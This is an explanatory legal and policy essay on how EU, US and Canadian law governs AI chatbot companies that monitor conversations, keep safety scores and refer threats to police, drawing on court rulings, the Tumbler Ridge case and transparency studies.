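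Twitter did something close to this example between 2013 and 2019. It collected phone numbers and email addresses from more than 140 million users to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target adverts. In 2022 it paid $150 million to settle a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission had no compatibility test to apply, so it argued that Twitter had deceived its users and broken an earlier settlement. That argument works only against a company that has made a promise, and in this case it took years to have any effect.

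The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a more sympathetic case in 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customers' data into a test database to fix a server fault, then kept the copy for more than a year until a hacker found it. The Court indicated that fixing the fault was close enough to the original purpose of serving customers, but that keeping the copy afterwards broke the rule against storing personal data longer than necessary. By the same reasoning, a company could probably use flagged chats to correct its classifier's mistakes, but not keep them indefinitely in case they became useful.

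Purpose limitation does little to prevent a referral to the police, though it blocks the advert for sleeping pills. Article 6(4) of the GDPR makes an exception where a necessary and proportionate law allows data to be reused to prevent or investigate crime. The GDPR's preamble also treats reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security as a legitimate interest of the organisation that holds the data.

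Even a law without such an exception may not stop the police from getting the data. In 2021 German law allowed data from Luca, a contact-tracing app, to be used only for infection control. After a man had a fatal fall outside a restaurant in Mainz that November, the police obtained the contact details of 21 guests through the local health office. According to the app's makers, the office did this by simulating an infection. Luca's encryption required both the restaurant and the health office to release the data, and both did. When journalists uncovered the case, prosecutors apologised, admitted that they had lacked a sufficient legal basis and said they would not use the data. Unlike in Singapore, where the law allowed the police to obtain such data, people in Germany could object afterwards and win.

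### Orders to monitor everyone

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, bars governments and courts from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor what they carry or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. It covers "intermediary services", which transmit or host other people's information, such as broadband and social networks. Chatbots fit this category awkwardly because the company stores what users type, as a host does, but its own model writes the replies.

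The ban is older than the Act, and it has held in court. A Belgian music-rights society wanted the internet provider Scarlet to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. The Court of Justice refused in 2011, and in 2012 it refused a similar order against the social network Netlog. These orders would have gone much further than the one against BT, which had to block a named site.

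The Court narrowed the ban in 2019. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove an insulting post about her and any copies. The Court held that a judge may order a host to find and remove identical posts, and also equivalent ones if the host doesn't have to assess their meaning for itself. Facebook might have to scan everyone's posts, but the Court treated this as a specific duty because the order identified what to look for. The ban therefore limits how vague a compulsory search can be more than how many people it can cover. An order to look for anyone planning violence would be too vague to pass, because the host would have to judge every message.

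The ban on ordering companies to search everything also doesn't stop them from monitoring by choice. Under the Digital Services Act, they don't lose their protection from liability just because they search for illegal content in good faith. If a host learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the authorities. If chatbot companies count as hosts, OpenAI has less discretion over what it reports in the EU than in the United States, where reporting a threat of violence is optional.

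### Keeping records about everyone

A 2006 EU law required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said, for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck the law down on 8 April 2014, in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. The court objected that the law covered practically the whole population, including people without even an indirect connection to serious crime. The law also set no adequate limits on who could see the records and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.

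Governments did not give up. Several kept similar national laws, and in 2016 the Court ruled against those too. It added that authorities must tell people they have accessed their data once doing so can no longer harm an investigation. Since then the Court has allowed some exceptions:

| Year | What the Court allowed or refused |
|---|---|
| 2020 | States may order companies to keep everyone's records during a serious, genuine threat to national security, for a limited but renewable period and with independent review. To fight serious crime, they may order companies to keep everyone's IP addresses, and other records about particular people or places. |
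| 2022 | In cases from Ireland and Germany, the Court again refused to let states keep everyone's call and location records to fight ordinary serious crime, even murder. |
| 2024 | France may use stored IP addresses to identify people suspected of sharing pirated films and music, if it keeps the addresses strictly separate from data that could reveal their private lives. |

The main rule has survived twelve years of heavy pressure from governments. But in four years the Court widened the exception for IP addresses from serious crime to film piracy, reasoning that an address alone reveals little and may be the only clue to who committed an offence online. The national security exception has stretched further. France's highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that the threat of terrorism justified keeping everyone's records, and the government renewed the order by annual decree in the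 following years, so the emergency measure now looks much like the permanent system the Court struck down.

Courts would very probably strike down a European law that made chatbot companies keep every conversation for the police, because the text of a chat reveals far more than a list of phone calls. But these rulings are about records that governments order companies to keep. Anthropic chose to keep safety scores for up to seven years, so the 2014 ruling doesn't directly apply to those scores. Only the GDPR's general rule on storage does, and nobody seems to have tested how that rule applies to a classifier's scores.

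### American police and the third-party doctrine

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches, and the police usually need a warrant. For decades this did little to protect people's information when a company held it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) traces this lack of protection to two earlier cases. In 1976 the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. In 1979 it held the same for the phone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people who share information with a company take the risk that it will reach the government.

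If courts applied the doctrine strictly, police could read any chat without a warrant, because users give their words to the company. An American statute protects the contents of email, but a judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute covers ChatGPT. The constitutional rule may therefore matter more to chatbot users than to email users.

The Supreme Court had already refused in 2018 to extend the doctrine to a week of location records from a phone company. *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, concerned only two hours of records. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google found them in Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. More than 500 million people had turned the service on. Google eventually gave the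 police three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

Six justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court says the third-party doctrine did not apply because the records were extremely revealing and users had not really "shared" them with Google in the ordinary sense. The government argued that people had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan replied that almost everything on a smartphone requires a similar choice, including sending an email or saving a photo. She compared Location History to emails, documents and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

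The reasoning in *Chatrie* fits chatbots well, although the case did not decide anything about them. A chat history can reveal at least as much as a map of someone's movements, and people return to it much as they return to a diary or an old email. The government's best reply would be that chatbot users deliberately type their words to a company's product, whereas a phone collects locations in the background. That difference is real, but it applies equally to the documents and photos that Kagan used as examples.

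The ruling has done little for Chatrie himself so far. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to an appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The trial judge had found it unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The outcome could affect other warrants used to identify an unknown person, such as the one served on OpenAI to find out who had typed certain prompts. Under the ruling, police can still act without a warrant in an emergency.

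Before this ruling, Google was the main restraint on the search. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in her separate opinion that the police first asked for more data on all 19 phones found near the bank, and reduced the list to nine only because Google insisted. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This design change ended the practice at Google almost a year before the Court ruled, although Google could reverse the change.

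### When a company searches by choice

The Fourth Amendment applies only to the government and people acting for it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look at what the employees had already seen. Under this private-search rule, police may repeat a private search but generally need a warrant to go further.

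When a company scans messages, it can matter in court whether the government then searches further than the company did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four pictures attached to an email with a known child abuse image. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened the message and all four pictures. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC counted as part of the government, because federal law gives it special powers and duties, and that the analyst had searched further than AOL, whose software had compared one picture and had not read the message. Ackerman still lost, because the courts later allowed the evidence on the grounds that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

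In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four of Wilson's pictures by hash match, and Google reported them without any employee looking at his copies. A police investigator then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled this an unlawful search and overturned the conviction, because the investigator learned more from seeing the pictures than he had from Google's report. Other appeals courts had accepted similar searches, reasoning that a hash match leaves almost no doubt about what a file contains. A California state court had approved the same search of Wilson's files in a separate prosecution.

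Under the private-search rule, if an OpenAI reviewer has read a flagged conversation, police can probably read the same messages without a warrant once OpenAI hands them over. If only a classifier has processed the conversation, a court that follows *Wilson* would probably require a warrant. Human review protects users from the software's mistakes, but it may also let police read their messages without a judge's approval.

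A private company's search counts as a government search if the government requires it or encourages it strongly enough. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests by private railways as government searches. This included tests that federal rules permitted but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results.

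American law seems designed to avoid this problem. Companies must report child abuse images that they find, but the statute expressly does not require them to look for any. Courts have relied on this when holding that companies scan as private parties. If Congress instead required AI companies to scan every chat for threats, defendants could argue that each scan was a government search without a warrant. Judges might then exclude the evidence, which could make some dangerous people harder to convict. Such a law might still survive, since the Court upheld the railway tests as a safety measure. But those tests were meant to prevent accidents, and a system that exists to send cases to the police would be harder to defend on that ground.

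Official pressure on AI companies is growing. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition of state and local prosecutors is urging them to do more to stop people from planning gun violence with their products. The prosecutors have not ordered the companies to act, and courts would probably still treat the companies as private. But after *Skinner*, a defence lawyer has good reason to ask how much officials encouraged a scan.

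### British Columbia's investigation

Courts usually see one user's case at a time, but a regulator can examine the whole system if it can get the documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating OpenAI in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The commissioner's office asked the company for information and later ordered it to produce certain documents. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

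OpenAI is entitled to dispute what investigators may see. Regulators can ask for too much, and documents about how a company handles threats may include private details about users who did nothing wrong. But more than eight months after the shooting, that dispute was holding up the investigation. Users have less power than the commissioner to find out whether OpenAI handled the account properly.

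The commissioner, Michael Harvey, has also criticised the law he enforces, which assumes that people consent to what organisations do with their personal information. Harvey (2026), in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, said that consent had been "warped beyond recognition", and compared giving it today to sitting in an airliner's cockpit with a thick manual and controls that may not be connected to anything. ChatGPT's users have formally agreed to monitoring by accepting its terms, so a law based only on consent would offer them little protection. British Columbia's law also requires that an organisation's purpose be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate. That would be a better basis for judging a safety system, since most people would presumably accept a search for planned murders and object to a search for protesters.

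### What companies disclose and why they hold back

Without an order from a regulator or court, outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in December 2025. None named a staff member, manager or board member accountable for responsible AI. When they questioned the chatbots, GPT-4o answered that OpenAI trained on conversations only if users opted in, while the newer GPT-5 answered that OpenAI might do so unless users opted out. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots have no verified knowledge of their makers' systems, so these answers are weak evidence of how OpenAI handles chats.

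Aaronson and Moreno's later paper *AI Accomplices?*, which the Canadian think tank CIGI published on 23 November 2026, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta disclose about how they handle violent content. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) finds that Anthropic's policies on referrals describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers choose not to report.

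The user who threatened Anthropic's chief executive in August wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. The delay might reflect a careful assessment or a queue that nobody checked over the weekend. Four days was too long to wait if the threat was serious, and it is hard to see why the case was an emergency if it could wait that long.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. The best is that people who know a threshold can stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and people split larger sums into smaller deposits so often that Congress made the practice a crime in 1986. Details of a referral could also identify the person reported or warn a suspect. A more self-interested reason is that anyone who sues a company can measure its conduct against a published standard.

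The risk of evasion is a strong reason to keep classifier scores secret but a weak reason to keep referral criteria secret. Somebody who knows that OpenAI reports credible and imminent threats can avoid a report only by keeping such threats out of ChatGPT, which also means doing without its help. Companies could publish much more than they do now without revealing any scores. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911* summarises one proposal, from New York University's Center on Tech Policy. A person would review each case, and companies would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Companies would have discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users to 988, the American crisis line. Requiring threats to be specific would make the proposal stricter than OpenAI's current criteria, and might have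 excluded the Tumbler Ridge account.

When even the criteria are too sensitive to publish, a company can show them to a regulator or court. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that a company that wants to keep its scoring method secret must submit the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. AI companies could likewise show their thresholds to a regulator without revealing them to would-be attackers.

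### Notice and appeal

People can't challenge a referral they never hear about. British Columbia's privacy law and Canada's federal one require an organisation to notify anyone whose information it discloses in an emergency, but American law does not. A company could delay the notice, as the Court of Justice's 2016 ruling lets European authorities do, to avoid prompting a violent person to act sooner or destroy evidence.

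Appeals inside a company correct some mistakes. Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. But Mark, the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, lost his Google account even though he sent the company a police report clearing him, and nobody outside Google had to approve that decision.

European law sometimes gives people more protection. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect them. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied this to drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. It also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold an explanation. Later that year, in a case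 about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

These rulings could apply to safety monitoring. If OpenAI's reviewers approved nearly every ban that its software proposed, a European user could argue that the software had made the decision. To prove it, the user would need to know how often reviewers disagree with the software, a figure that no large AI company publishes.

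The table compares these safeguards by what happened when somebody relied on them.

| Safeguard | A case that tested it | Does it work without the company's goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | OpenAI loosened its referral criteria, and the public learned of it only after Tumbler Ridge | Not unless a law requires publication, as Canada's Bill C-34 would |
| Outside audit | British Columbia's commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI went to court | Yes, if the courts uphold the order, but slowly |
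| Notice to the user | OpenAI told users when a New York court made it keep their deleted chats, although they could do little about it | Only where the law requires notice |
| Appeal | Uber's drivers won in court, while Mark failed with Google | Only if someone outside the company can overrule it |
| Expiry date | The EU's scanning exception expired on schedule, but most companies kept scanning and legislators revived it | It ends the legal permission, not necessarily the practice |

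### Exceptions for safety

In CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026), Caio Machado of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argues that without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies. The cases mostly support this. A company's policy can't override the warrant requirement, the ban on general monitoring orders or the limits on compulsory data retention. But all three restrain governments, and a company can make a warrant unnecessary by volunteering a conversation. Purpose limitation is the main rule that restrains the company's own choices. Violations can bring GDPR fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, but the rule applies only where European law does.

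Each of these limits has an exception for safety. American police can act without a warrant in an emergency, European governments can keep everyone's records during a threat to national security, and the GDPR allows reports of possible crimes. Most people would want some exception of this kind, and would soon reject a rule that made the police wait for a judge while someone was being attacked.

The exceptions differ most in who checks them. When a European government claims that national security requires keeping everyone's records, a court or independent body must be able to review that claim. An American company's decision that a chat reveals an emergency needs no such review. A judge could review each emergency disclosure within a few days, without delaying the call to the police, and decide when to tell the user.
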